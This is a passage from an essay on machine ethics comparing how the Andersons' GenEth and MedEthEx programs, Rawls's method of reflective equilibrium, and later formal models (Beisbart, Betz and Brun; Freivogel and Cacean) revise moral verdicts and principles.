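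| 2 | The driver drifts in and out of lane with nothing ahead | Take control |
| 3 | The driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control |
| 4 | The driver, alone, brakes for a bale of hay, and a vehicle close behind will hit the car | Take control |
| 5 | The driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control |
| 6 | A person is in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake | Take control |

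In case 1 the two actions differ only in how far they respect the driver's autonomy. GenEth therefore learns a principle with one clause and a single bound, which rules out any action that respects autonomy substantially less than its alternative. In case 2 this principle would leave the drifting driver in control, but the ethicist's verdict is that the car should take over. GenEth then narrows the clause so that it no longer supports an action that is worse at keeping the car in its lane, and adds a second clause for actions that are better at it.

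For case 3, the ethicist adds two features, the speed limit and harm to people, but the existing principle already gives the right answer, so it stays the same. For case 4, she adds no features but decides that the scales for preventing a collision and preventing harm are too short, and extends both from ±1 to ±2. GenEth then narrows one clause again and adds another for preventing collisions.

After four cases, the principle is still badly wrong about the fifth and sixth. In case 6, where a person is in front of the car, its clauses support leaving the driver in control. The clause that protects autonomy makes an exception only for the greatest difference in harm on the new scale, and the Andersons score the danger to the pedestrian one step lower than the danger in the hay-bale case. When the ethicist enters case 6, the principle has to change, and rightly, since a verdict that a car should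 not run somebody down should override a rule learned from four examples.

Other conflicts are less clear. The principle learned from all six cases would have the car take over from a driver who is only slightly above the speed limit, if an ethicist scores this speeding one step below that in case 5. She may find the takeover officious and enter the opposite verdict, in which case GenEth would raise the bound on speeding. But she might object only because she, like many drivers, habitually goes a little too fast, so the principle could be right and her verdict mistaken. GenEth treats this conflict exactly as it treats the one about the pedestrian.

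Whenever a new case comes in, GenEth discards its old principle and learns one again from all the verdicts. A principle that has given the right answer in fifty cases therefore gets no extra weight for that record when it conflicts with the verdict on the fifty-first.

### When two verdicts contradict each other

GenEth recognises one kind of conflict that amending a principle can't resolve. If two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, no principle that depends only on those features can fit both. This never happens in the driving example, where the ethicist lengthens the scales for case 4 on her own initiative rather than to resolve a contradiction.

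*GENETH*, an earlier paper on the program by Anderson and Anderson, works through two real contradictions. In one, a system reminds a patient to take his medicine and must decide whether to notify an overseer if he refuses. An ethicist has judged that when the medicine would bring only a small benefit, the system should respect the patient's autonomy and not notify anyone. She then enters a case in which the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and judges that the system should notify. Both cases have the same scores, so the program detects a contradiction. She resolves it by lengthening the scale for benefit and giving the larger benefit a higher score.

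The second contradiction requires a new feature. The medicine again brings a small benefit, but this time the patient doesn't respond at all. The ethicist thinks the overseer should be notified, although the case's existing features match those of the earlier case in which she wanted no notification. She realises that a lack of interaction with the patient matters in itself and adds a duty to maximise interaction.

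The Andersons' program locates a distinction that the ethicist drew without stating, and requires her to state it. It also requests cases that would contradict those it already has. This contributes to moral reasoning, because much progress in ethics consists of discovering that two apparently similar cases differ in a way that matters. Summaries of the Andersons' work as generalisation from cases tend to miss this.

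In the 2014 paper, Anderson and Anderson explain why a contradiction should lead to a new distinction. "If the original determinations are correct", they write, the cases must differ either in their features or in degree. The inference is sound, but it assumes that both verdicts are correct. Two contradictory verdicts on the same description show that the description is inadequate or that at least one of the verdicts is wrong. GenEth lets users act on the second possibility by editing or deleting a case. The program in the earlier paper goes further and, when it finds a contradiction, prompts the user to change one of the verdicts, add a feature or lengthen a scale.

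GenEth presents withdrawing a verdict as one of several ways to resolve a contradiction. But it gives no reason to prefer that option and no help in deciding which of the two verdicts to withdraw. In both contradictions, the ethicist keeps her verdicts and changes the description. GenEth also compares verdicts only with each other, so it never prompts the user to reconsider a verdict because it conflicts with a well-supported principle.

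GenEth comes close when it checks that the action marked as right does better than the alternative on at least one duty. This check applies a general moral claim, roughly that an action can't be preferable unless it is better in some respect, and the claim can conflict with a verdict. In the medication example, the ethicist first says that the system should not notify the overseer about a small benefit, but the only duty considered so far is to maximise benefit, which favours notifying. The program rejects the case as described and prompts her for a missing feature, and she adds respect for autonomy. It doesn't raise the possibility that her verdict is mistaken. The programmers built in the check rather than deriving it from cases, and no case can overturn it.

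An ethicist can always keep a verdict she likes by adding a feature. A doctor might accept one patient's ill-informed refusal but press another patient whose situation has the same scores, because she saw the first at the end of a long shift and wanted to go home. If she enters "saves the doctor's time" as a feature of accepting, the contradiction disappears, and GenEth infers a duty to maximise the saving of doctors' time. The program prompts her to confirm the duty, which can be a safeguard, as in the medication example, where the ethicist declines to confirm a duty to minimise benefit. But a doctor who has not noticed her own bias may well confirm the duty that expresses it.

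### Three ways out of the tablets case

The ethicists could handle the tablets case better by adding a lower degree of harm to their description, so that slight discomfort scores 1, an earlier death from incurable cancer 2, and a stroke or a preventable death from infection 3. The program would still need only four clauses. It would support a second attempt when an ill-informed refusal leads to more than slight harm, so it would again require the stroke patient's doctor to try. GenEth would not prompt the ethicists to make this change, because no earlier case has the same description as the new one. They would have to think of it themselves, like the ethicist with the bale of hay.

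| What the ethicists change | Slight discomfort | Probable stroke |
|---|---|---|
| The principle, by narrowing clause 3 and adding a clause with few bounds | Accept | Accept |
| The description, by adding a lower degree of harm | Accept | Try again |
| The verdict | Try again | Try again |

Withdrawing the verdict also protects the stroke patient and leaves the principle unchanged, but doctors must then press patients over trivial discomforts. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the ethicists still think their verdict is right after seeing it beside the principle.

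### What Rawls requires

Rawls's 1951 paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, contains both the Andersons' attitude to counterexamples and its opposite. It says that the only way to show that an explication is unsatisfactory is to find considered judgments that it contradicts or fails to yield. At this stage, a principle always gives way when it conflicts with a verdict. If Rawls had stopped there, MedEthEx and GenEth would be faithful models of his procedure.

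The last of Rawls's four tests allows a principle to overrule a judgment. A principle gains support if it shows "a capacity to hold its own" against some of the considered judgments of competent judges. When people compare the principle with such a judgment, they must come to feel that the judgment is incorrect. Rawls therefore allows a complete explication to leave out the considered judgments that it leads people to reject.

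In Rawls's example, people often condemn someone for a character trait he could not have changed by choosing differently. This conflicts with the rule that we should not morally condemn people for such traits. Rawls says that when someone points out the conflict, people frequently decide they were wrong to blame him and accept the rule. A program that learned only from their original verdicts would instead have learned that it is right to condemn people for such traits.

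Rawls calls a reason for such a reversal "desirable, although not essential". Ideally we would discover that the abandoned judgment came from a factual mistake or a narrow bias. If we don't, the principle may still prevail, as long as the judgment continues to seem wrong on reflection. The Andersons therefore can't be faulted merely because GenEth gives no reason for withdrawing a verdict. But Rawls does require that the judgment be confronted with a principle that has already passed his other three tests, and GenEth confronts verdicts only with other verdicts.

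Twenty years later, Rawls recognises certain judgments as "provisional fixed points", but he adds almost at once that even these are liable to revision, unlike the training examples in MedEthEx, which are beyond challenge. On his account, we reach equilibrium partly by withdrawing judgments and conforming them to principle, and the judgments that finally match the principles are "duly pruned and adjusted".

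This pruning does not end when the judgments and principles agree. In the passage that follows, reprinted in *A Theory of Justice Excerpts* (2015), Rawls warns that the equilibrium may not be stable, partly because particular cases may lead us to revise our judgments. The Andersons use a new case to test the principle, but for Rawls it can also change older verdicts. After considering the man with the tablets, the ethicists might return to the virus patient and wonder whether they let him go too easily.

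Even narrow reflective equilibrium permits what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quoting Rawls, calls the "smoothing out of certain irregularities" in a person's initial judgments. A doctor who seeks only this narrow form may therefore drop a stray verdict that conflicts with an otherwise good principle. The Andersons' algorithms can't drop a verdict by themselves, so an ethicist working with GenEth has to do it.

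### When should the verdict lose?

This doesn't mean the ethicists should withdraw their verdict about the tablets. A principle gives them reason to reject a verdict only if it has support from elsewhere, and the original verdicts don't support the MedEthEx principle in cases of harm without lost benefit. If the ethicists have independent grounds to think harm matters more than lost benefit, they may keep the principle. Without such grounds, withdrawing the verdict would mean giving up a shared conviction because of a quirk in the program's search.

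Suppose instead that the man refuses the same tablets on long-standing religious grounds, so that his refusal is fully autonomous, and the ethicists say that his doctor should try again. This conflicts with their verdict in the antibiotic case that the doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal even though the man will die. Unless the ethicists can point to a further difference between the cases, they should withdraw their verdict about the tablets.

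MedEthEx can't handle this conflict. The differentials for accepting are −4, −4, +3 for the dying man and −2, 0, +3 for the man with the tablets. Any clause made of lower bounds that covers the first set also covers the second, so the program can't fit both verdicts. GenEth's check for contradictions would also miss the problem. The Andersons describe it as looking for cases that have the same features to the same degree, and these cases differ in degree. The ethicists have good reason to revise a verdict here, but neither program would alert them to this.

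It would not be hard to extend the check to flag any verdict that becomes harder to defend as the case for it gets weaker, and to show the ethicist both cases. This would bring it closer to Rawls's fourth test, since she would be weighing a verdict against a general claim. But the Andersons would still have to decide what happens next. If the program always prompted for a new feature, it would help her avoid weighing the verdict against the claim.

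### Could a learner dismiss the verdict as noise?

MedEthEx and GenEth require a principle to fit every verdict exactly, but many rule learners don't. A learner that tolerates noise treats some examples as probable errors and leaves them uncovered if covering them would make the rules much more complicated. Such a learner might keep the original four clauses and ignore the verdict about the tablets. It would then reach the same result as the ethicists who withdrew the verdict, which might suggest that machine learning already has the step that seemed to be missing.

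A learner that ignores a verdict to get a simpler rule may ignore the wrong one. Three of the four original verdicts fit the simple rule that a doctor should try again unless the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. The exception is the verdict on the virus patient. In MedEthEx's language, two clauses cover the other three verdicts, but covering all four takes four clauses, so the virus verdict is a strong candidate to drop for simplicity. Yet it is the only one of the four that shows that the stakes matter, and that a doctor need not keep pressing an ill-informed patient to take a medicine of little value. If the ethicists compared that verdict with the simpler rule, most would probably keep the verdict.

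With the tablets verdict added, the five verdicts need five clauses. Dropping the tablets verdict removes one clause, while dropping either the virus verdict or the cancer verdict removes two. By this measure, the tablets verdict is not the most expendable, although it is the one that contradicts the principle.

A defender could say that these numbers show only that five examples are too few. Noise-tolerant learning needs enough sound examples to make the bad ones stand out, and Anderson and Anderson chose inductive logic programming partly because agreed verdicts in ethics are scarce. With thousands of verdicts, a learner could better distinguish sound ones from bad ones. Rawls offers some support for this, since he expects individual predilections to cancel out when an explication covers the judgments of many people on a wide variety of cases.

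But he is thinking of disagreement between judges. If one ethicist out of ten wants to press the man with the tablets, her isolation is some evidence that she is mistaken. Rawls's conditions for considered judgments already screen out verdicts on which competent judges are divided. In the constructed case, however, all the ethicists agree. Their verdict is unusual only compared with verdicts about other patients, and that may mean that this patient's situation is unusual.

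Anderson and Anderson suggest something closer to the version that Rawls could accept. Clauses might carry a probability, perhaps based on how large a majority of ethicists agreed on the training examples behind them, and they suggest that probabilistic inductive logic programming could do this. A clause based on a narrow majority would then count for less than one based on near-unanimity. This would improve any system that must act on contested verdicts, but it still measures only how many people hold a verdict. It can't detect a mistake that nearly everyone shares, and Rawls's example of misplaced blame may be such a mistake. If most people in the training data condemn others for traits they could not help, a noise-tolerant learner will preserve the error and discard the few verdicts that avoid it.

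Discarding an outlier therefore resembles revising a judgment only in its effect on the rule. On Rawls's account, people withdraw a verdict when they have compared it with the principle and no longer believe it. When a learner leaves a verdict uncovered by its rule, the ethicists who gave that verdict still believe it as firmly as before. If shown the result, they might agree that they had been wrong, in which case the learner would have prompted a real revision. Or they might point out that the learner had discarded their most instructive case.

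### Can a person revise verdicts without a principle?

People often change their minds about a case by comparing it with another case rather than with an explicit rule. The doctor might change her mind about her stubborn patient, without consulting any rule, because someone tells her that he is just like the one she let go last week. If most moral revision works like this, it may not matter so much that GenEth never weighs verdicts against principles.

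The philosopher Marcello Guarini has studied this possibility with neural networks, programs that learn to classify examples by adjusting numerical connections, without producing explicit rules. In his early work, as Anderson and Anderson describe it, a network classifies actions that involve killing or allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on motives and consequences. Guarini also examines how contrasting cases can lead someone to test and revise a classification. His target is particularism, the view that sound moral reasoning doesn't depend on general principles. If a network could classify cases well and correct itself without principles, particularists would have a working model of such reasoning.

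Guarini concludes that particularists have some legitimate insights but may underestimate certain kinds of principle. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* he gives an important role to contributory standards, which state that a feature counts for or against an action without settling the overall verdict. He sees these standards as attempts to put into words the dimensions along which cases resemble each other. Analogies come in degrees, since one case may be more like a second than like a third, and he doubts that the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's particularism can explain this.

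Suppose a colleague claims that the doctor must treat the virus patient and the cancer patient the same way, because both have misunderstood their situations. The doctor can answer that the cancer patient has much more to lose. Neither of them has stated a rule that would settle every refusal, but they disagree about a general question, whether the size of the loss matters, and the answer will affect their other verdicts too. So revising a verdict by analogy seems to need something general, though much less than the complete decision principle that the Andersons' programs produce.

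Mainstream accounts of reflective equilibrium include principles, but the method may work without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the index to Rawls's *Political Liberalism* defines reflective equilibrium as a state in which "judgments at all levels of generality are in line on due reflection". Under this definition, a general judgment about the importance of a patient's loss could overrule a verdict even if nobody had formulated a principle. This makes the method easier to satisfy in one respect, but a machine would still need a way to use the general judgment to assess the verdict.

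A trained network has no explicit principle that a verdict could conflict with. According to Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, we can interpret the network's internal arrangement of cases as having implicit reasons for its structure, but the network alone can't represent reasons explicitly or offer them to anyone. If somebody relabels an example and retrains the network, its classifications of similar cases may also change, but this results from the new training data, and the decision to relabel came from outside the network.

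Guarini suggests, however, that other processes could use the similarities a network finds between cases to reason from one case to another. He expects these similarities to help with local coherence, among limited groups of cases, but not to deliver global coherence, because the computation would be too demanding. This approach might remedy a weakness in GenEth, which tests for contradiction only when two descriptions match exactly. A network could pick out pairs of cases that are similar but have opposite labels, and an ethicist could then review them. She would still have to decide, for each pair, whether she had overlooked a difference or made a mistake.

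## Formal models that revise judgments as well as principles

In both GenEth and Guarini's networks, an ethicist decides when to give up a verdict. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) gives a rule for that decision. Critics of reflective equilibrium had said that talk of mutual adjustment is too vague to rule anything out, and that it might turn out to be incoherent if spelled out. In reply, the paper presents a model that a computer can run, in which both judgments and principles change.

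### Sentences, commitments and theories

The model represents a topic as a finite pool of sentences, together with the negation of each. For moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley, the pool might contain the verdict that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five people, and the general claim that one must always save as many lives as possible. Whoever sets up the model also lists the arguments that show which sentences imply which others. The pool and the list of arguments stay fixed while the model runs.

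The agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They can be verdicts or general claims, and she doesn't need a view on every sentence in the pool. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but she can accept sentences that are inconsistent in a less obvious way, such as the two trolley sentences above.

A theory is a set of sentences from the same pool. Beisbart and colleagues call these sentences the theory's principles. The theory must be fully consistent, and its content is everything that follows from its principles. Any sentence can be a principle, even a verdict, although a verdict usually implies little. The agent's commitments and her theory are separate sets that may overlap. Separating them preserves Rawls's distinction between the judgments a person believes and a principle she is only examining.

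The agent starts with her initial commitments and chooses the theory that scores best given them. She then chooses the commitments that score best given that theory. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything.

### The achievement function

The score is a weighted sum of three measures, each of which is at most 1:

*Z* = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1. Account measures how well the theory's content matches the agent's current commitments. Systematicity rewards a theory for having few principles relative to its content. Faithfulness measures how much of her initial commitments the agent has kept. If the pool contains *N* sentences, not counting negations, the measures are:

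- account = 1 − (*D* / *N*)², where *D* adds 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every sentence that the theory implies but the agent has no view on
- systematicity = 1 − ((*p* − 1) / *c*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *c* the number of sentences in the theory's content
- faithfulness = 1 − (*L* / *N*)², where *L* is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed

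The agent can add new commitments without a faithfulness penalty. The 0.3 penalty in account gives her a reason to add those her theory implies, because doing so improves the match between her commitments and the theory.

Because the model squares the deviation from a perfect match, the first misfit carries a small penalty and each further misfit adds a larger one. Beisbart and colleagues want small deviations to make almost no difference and large ones to matter. In their example, this choice affects which judgments are kept.

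### How a judgment loses

The example uses seven sentences without content, s1 to s7. Sentence s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and not-s6, while s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and not-s4, so s1 and s2 exclude each other. One can think of s1 and s2 as rival principles and of s3 to s7 as verdicts. Beisbart and colleagues work step by step through a case in which the agent begins by accepting all five verdicts and neither principle. Her verdicts are consistent, but neither principle fits all of them.

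The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The formulas then give these scores:

| Step | Theory | Commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a theory | s2, s3 | s3, s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2. Revise commitments | s2, s3 | not-s1, s2, s3, not-s4, s5, s6, s7 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
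| 3. Choose a theory | s2 | as in step 2 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4. Revise commitments | s2 | not-s1, s2, not-s4, s5, s6, s7 | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

In step 1, the principle s2 covers three of the verdicts, and the theory includes s3 as a second principle only to cover s3 itself. The theory conflicts with s4, so in step 2 the agent reverses her view of s4. She also adopts s2 and rejects s1, which carries no penalty.

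In step 3, she removes s3 from the theory. The simpler theory, with one principle, gains about 0.011 on systematicity but loses about 0.007 on account, because she still accepts s3 and the theory no longer implies it. In step 4, she also gives up s3 as a commitment, which regains the 0.007 on account and loses 0.006 on faithfulness, a net gain of about 0.001.

With the original commitments, the theory consisting of s2 alone scores 0.952, lower than the 0.970 for s2 and s3 together. It becomes the better theory only after the agent changes her mind about s4. So a revised judgment can change which theory is best, and the new theory can then overturn another judgment.

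The last step depends on a narrow margin. The agent has already given up one initial commitment, and because the penalty squares the number of departures, a second departure adds three times as much as the first. She therefore drops s3 only if the weight of account is more than three times the weight of faithfulness. The weights are 0.35 and 0.10, so she drops it. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 and systematicity 0.53, she would keep s3 for good.

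The model doesn't represent how firmly she believes s3, so it would drop s3 in the same way whether it was a passing hunch or one of Rawls's provisional fixed points. Beisbart and colleagues call this an obvious limitation. They say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add, and that they left them out to limit the number of adjustable parameters.

The agent can also give up a general claim. In another of their cases, she initially accepts s2 along with the verdicts s3, s4 and s5, which is inconsistent because s2 implies not-s4. All three verdicts follow from s1, so the model adopts s1 as its theory, and the agent gives up s2 and keeps her verdicts.

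### Why the process stops, and where it can stop

The process always ends at a fixed point, a state that neither step can change. Each step picks the best available option, and the agent keeps what she has if it is already among the best, so every change raises the score. A finite pool allows only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, and the process can't return to an earlier one because the score would have to fall. It must therefore run out of changes.

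A fixed point need not be the best state, which Beisbart and colleagues call a global optimum. The agent alternates between changing her theory and changing her commitments, so she can reach a state that neither change alone would improve, although changing both together would. A person might be stuck in the same way with a moral outlook that she could improve only by replacing most of it.

The theory and commitments in the best state need not match perfectly either. A full equilibrium in the model is a global optimum in which the theory implies every commitment and nothing else. A weaker kind requires only that the theory and commitments at the optimum be consistent. The agent who keeps s3 because faithfulness weighs 0.12 reaches only the weaker kind. Her state is the best available under those weights, but her theory doesn't imply one of her commitments.

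This seems to describe many thoughtful people reasonably well. A doctor might have a good principle about refusals and one conviction that none of her principles explains, and under the model there is a sense in which she is right to keep both.

### How often the model reaches a full equilibrium

All four cases that Beisbart and colleagues describe end in full equilibria. To see whether this was typical, they ran 500 processes on the same seven sentences with random initial commitments. The fixed point was a global optimum in 95 per cent of these runs, and 75 per cent of those optima were full equilibria, or about 71 per cent of all runs. They then returned to the four original sets of commitments and varied the weights at random, again in 500 runs. Of these, 88 per cent ended at a global optimum, and 65 per cent of those optima were full equilibria, or about 57 per cent of all runs. In its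 summary, *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, the research group DebateLab@KIT calls a full equilibrium the likely result and treats this as a justification of the method.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran a much larger study with less encouraging results. They replaced the single hand-made set of arguments with 200 random ones, using pools of six to nine sentences plus negations. They tested each set with 20 random sets of initial commitments and 36 combinations of weights. They also compared the original model with three variants. One removes the squares from the formulas, another lets the agent change her view of only one sentence at a time, and the third does both. This makes 576,000 set-ups (*Introduction*).

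The results for full equilibria are in their chapter *Full RE States*, and those for global optima are in *Global Optima and Fixed Points*. The percentages count each fixed point once per set-up, no matter how many routes lead to it.

| Model | Fixed points that are global optima | Fixed points that are full equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 9.3% |
| Without squares | 73% | 23.5% |
| One sentence at a time | 33% | 5.2% |
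| One sentence at a time, without squares | 45% | 19.8% |

The original model finds a global optimum about three times in four, but fewer than one in ten of its fixed points are full equilibria. Better search would hardly raise that share, because only 11.5 per cent of the global optima are full equilibria.

Most of the difference from 2021 probably comes from the arguments. In the hand-made example, s1 and s2 each imply most of the pool, so a single principle can organise nearly everything. With random arguments, there may be no sentence that implies so much. The weights alone can't explain the difference, since the 2021 runs with random weights still reached full equilibrium more than half the time. Real moral debates presumably fall between the hand-made example and random arguments, because people propose principles in order to cover many cases. The 9.3 per cent is therefore a poor estimate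 of how often careful people would succeed, but it shows that the earlier success depended on a favourable example.

Freivogel and Cacean don't regard a low rate as a failure in itself. Someone who wants to make up her mind or understand a subject better may be satisfied with less than a full equilibrium. A model that forced every outlook into a perfect system would also be suspect.

The variants that change one sentence at a time resemble human reasoning more closely, and only they could handle a realistic topic. In their *Summary*, Freivogel and Cacean mention a reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's paper on the trolley problem that needs 25 sentences. With that many sentences, the original model would have to compare about 850 billion candidates each time it revised the commitments. But these variants find the best state less often, and their success rate falls as the pool grows.

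### What the weights decide

Removing the squares makes the effect of the weights easy to see. Each clash between a commitment and the theory then adds the same penalty, however many there are. If the agent changes a commitment to suit her theory, she lowers the account penalty by one unit and raises the faithfulness penalty by at most one unit. Freivogel and Cacean prove in *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants* that if account has the larger weight, every global optimum is a full equilibrium. They also prove that if faithfulness has the larger weight, the agent gives up none of her initial commitments at any global optimum, even if they contradict each other.

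With the squares in place, the change is gradual but goes in the same direction. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, because it lets people tidy up the prejudices they started with. Beisbart and colleagues answer that this depends on the weights. That is a fair answer about the model, but it doesn't resolve Brandt's objection until somebody says which weights are right. They consider whether the method itself might require particular weights, the topic might determine them, or each person might choose her own. They don't decide, and admit that with the last option the method would give little specific advice and might look arbitrary.

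The results also depend heavily on the starting commitments. In the 2024 simulations, a little over half of the random starting sets were consistent. The chapter *Consistency* reports that when the original model started from a consistent set, only about 4 per cent of its fixed points were inconsistent. When it started from a contradictory set, about 54 per cent of the fixed points still contained a contradiction. About half of the global optima did as well, so the contradictions come mainly from what the score rewards and only slightly from the search. These figures are averages over all 36 combinations of weights, and contradictions disappear more often when account weighs more than faithfulness.

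This applies only to logical contradictions. A consistent prejudice is harder to remove, because the score favors dropping it only when a simpler theory excludes it. The verdicts of the hospital doctors who fear lawsuits all fit one simple principle, so the model would reach a full equilibrium at once and leave every verdict in place.

### One person, several equilibria

In step 1 of the worked example, the theory made up of s1 and s7 gets the same score as the one made up of s2 and s3, and the model chooses between them at random. If it picks s1 and s7, the agent ends up with s1 as her only principle, and she accepts s4 and rejects s6 instead of the reverse. Both outcomes are full equilibria with the same score. They start from the same judgments and weights but differ in their principles and in two of the verdicts.

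In *General Ensemble Properties*, Freivogel and Cacean report that 62 per cent of the set-ups scored by the original formulas have more than one global optimum. The average number of global optima is about five, with wide variation, and it rises as systematicity gets more weight. The agent's alternating steps in the original process reached only about half of the global optima as fixed points.

The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave differences in people's starting judgments as one reason why reflective equilibrium may not bring them to agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that people can end up disagreeing even from the same starting point. They built a simulation of a community in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of her own.

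Their agents each begin with a rule and meet cases one at a time, rather than having all the sentences in view at once. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. When an agent's rule disagrees with her intuition about a case, she can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule, or change how closely a case must resemble the rule's description for the rule to apply.

Each of these responses can be reasonable, so two agents can both apply the method correctly and still come to disagree. Suppose two ethicists share the MedEthEx principle and the intuition that the doctor should leave the man with the tablets alone. One sets the intuition aside, and the other narrows the principle. They now have different rules, so the next patient may be a problem for only one of them.

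Baumgaertner and Lassiter made the task easier for their agents than it is for real people. In different runs, the agents shared intuitions, initial rules, ways of updating rules or strategies for dealing with conflict. Even with extensive help, the community had trouble settling on a small number of equilibria. Baumgaertner and Lassiter therefore argue that people reflecting alone would do no better.

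The qualification "alone" matters because the agents in these simulations never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that when real communities agree, it is probably partly because their members influence one another. Their result therefore doesn't show that ethicists are bound to disagree. It does weaken the Andersons' inference that a consensus about verdicts has a principle implicit in it, since ethicists who agreed on the four training verdicts may have had different rules in mind.

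### Two other designs

The Optimality Model is a probabilistic account of reflective equilibrium that starts from a person's credences, her degrees of confidence in various claims. She is in equilibrium if she accepts, or is prepared to accept, exactly what follows from one theory. That theory must be as comprehensive as possible and, by her own credences, more probable than any equally comprehensive rival. The model has no alternating steps and no weights for account or faithfulness.

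This account can also require someone to give up a judgment she thinks is probably true. Suppose a doctor takes four complete theories of patient care seriously. She gives one a probability of 31 per cent and each of the others 23 per cent. If the first theory rejects a verdict and the other three support it, she is 69 per cent confident in the verdict. In equilibrium she must still give it up, because the most probable theory rejects it. Unlike Beisbart and colleagues' model, the account lets strength of conviction matter. But it requires her to say how probable she finds whole moral theories, which is harder than giving verdicts.

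Coherence networks, which the philosopher Paul Thagard developed, represent every judgment and principle as a node. Positive links join nodes that support each other, and negative links join nodes that conflict. A program then searches for the combination of accepted and rejected nodes that best satisfies the links. It can reject any node, so it can revise judgments as well as principles. Levent Yilmaz and colleagues used such a network in 2017 as a computational model of reflective equilibrium.

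Beisbart and colleagues object that these networks miss the core of the method because they never confront the agent's commitments with a separate theory. The objection is sound if reflective equilibrium requires a principle that someone can examine before believing it, as Rawls's early paper suggests. It is weaker under his late definition in *Political Liberalism*, which a network would seem to meet by bringing verdicts and general convictions into line. However, the designer still has to draw the links and set their strengths, and so decides in advance what supports what and by how much.

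### The man with the tablets again

Beisbart and colleagues' formulas can also be applied to the conflict that GenEth couldn't settle without an ethicist. In this example, the pool contains six sentences: the MedEthEx principle, the four training verdicts, and a fifth verdict that the doctor should leave alone the man with the tablets. The principle implies the four training verdicts and contradicts the fifth. The ethicists begin with all five verdicts and no principle, and the weights are unchanged.

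The best theory is the MedEthEx principle on its own, with a score of 0.984. No theory without this principle scores above 0.85, because such a theory has to list the verdicts one by one or leave most of them out. The ethicists then revise their verdict about the tablets and say that the doctor should try again, because this change loses less in faithfulness than it gains in account. The model has withdrawn a verdict because of a principle, which neither of the Andersons' programs can do.

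The result changes if the pool also contains the amended principle, which the program would learn from all five verdicts. This principle fits every verdict, so the model adopts it and keeps the verdict about the tablets, and the final score is a perfect 1. The amended principle has five clauses and the MedEthEx principle has four, but the model counts each as one principle. Beisbart and colleagues suggest keeping complicated principles out of the pool, but then whoever draws up the pool decides whether the model keeps the verdict.

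Under the amended principle, the doctor should also accept the refusal of the man who will probably have a stroke. The principle gets a perfect score only because the pool has no sentence about him. If the ethicists add the verdict that she should press him, each principle contradicts one of their six verdicts, and the scores are equal. The model then chooses at random between pressing one man over a few days of slight discomfort and accepting the refusal of another who will probably have a stroke. The second mistake is worse, but the model cannot record that one verdict matters more or that the ethicists are surer of it.

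The principle that distinguishes slight harm from worse harm fits all six verdicts, and the model would choose it if it were in the pool. But the model can't add sentences to the pool, so the ethicists would again have to think of the principle themselves.

### Is this more than tolerant rule learning?

The model closely resembles a noise-tolerant rule learner. In a full equilibrium, the agent's commitments are exactly what her theory implies, so account is always perfect. Full equilibria can therefore be compared only on how simple the theory is and how many of the initial commitments it fails to preserve. A noise-tolerant learner similarly weighs the simplicity of its rules against the number of examples they get wrong. When the formulas have no squares and account outweighs faithfulness, every best state is a full equilibrium, so finding the best state is the same task as finding the best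 rule for noisy data.

In that situation, the model adds the last step, replacing the judgments that don't fit the theory with the ones the theory implies. For Rawls, this step requires a person to change their mind, but in the model it follows from the arithmetic. A programmer could add the same step to a rule learner with a few lines of code, by having it return the verdicts its rule implies instead of the ones it was given.

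Two differences from ordinary rule learning remain. First, the agent's initial commitments can include general convictions, which can count against a theory from the beginning, whereas MedEthEx and GenEth accept only judged cases as data. Second, earlier revisions can affect later ones. In the worked example, a change of mind about s4 made a simpler theory attractive, which led the agent to give up s3. An ordinary rule learner has no counterpart to this because it compares every rule with the original data.

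Beisbart and colleagues built their model to show that the method of reflective equilibrium can be spelled out consistently, and to provide a tool for studying it, for example by testing how much it depends on the starting point. The model succeeds at both. They don't offer it as a source of moral advice. It covers only narrow reflective equilibrium, though they think one could add background theories. People must also supply the sentences, the arguments between them and the weights, just as they must supply duties and scores for the Andersons' programs.

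Their model also raises the question of whether a person is justified by reaching a good state or by taking the right steps to get there, which affects what a machine would have to imitate. Beisbart and colleagues mostly write as if the steps matter only as a means to the state, though they leave room for other views. If the state is what matters, a rule learner that reached the same principles and verdicts by another route would do just as well. If the steps matter in themselves, a program that produced the verdicts a person would reach by reflecting would not be enough, because she would still have to do the reflecting.

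## Background theories and rival principles

MedEthEx, GenEth and Beisbart and colleagues' formal model all work with judgments and principles alone. Daniels (1996) argues in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* that treating a moral theory as just these two parts makes justification in ethics nearly impossible, because we must either give one of them a privileged status or settle for consistency between them. Consistency is not enough, because the judgments may reflect only class, self-interest or historical accident. Daniels therefore adds a third set of beliefs, the background theories, which must also agree with the other two.

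### What the wide method adds

A person who seeks wide equilibrium compares rival principles, including some that don't match her present verdicts. For the doctor with reluctant patients, the rivals might include accepting every refusal by a competent adult and doing whatever will leave patients best off. MedEthEx also searches among possible principles, but it accepts a principle only if it fits every verdict. In the wide method, a principle that fits the verdicts badly can remain a candidate if there are good arguments for it.

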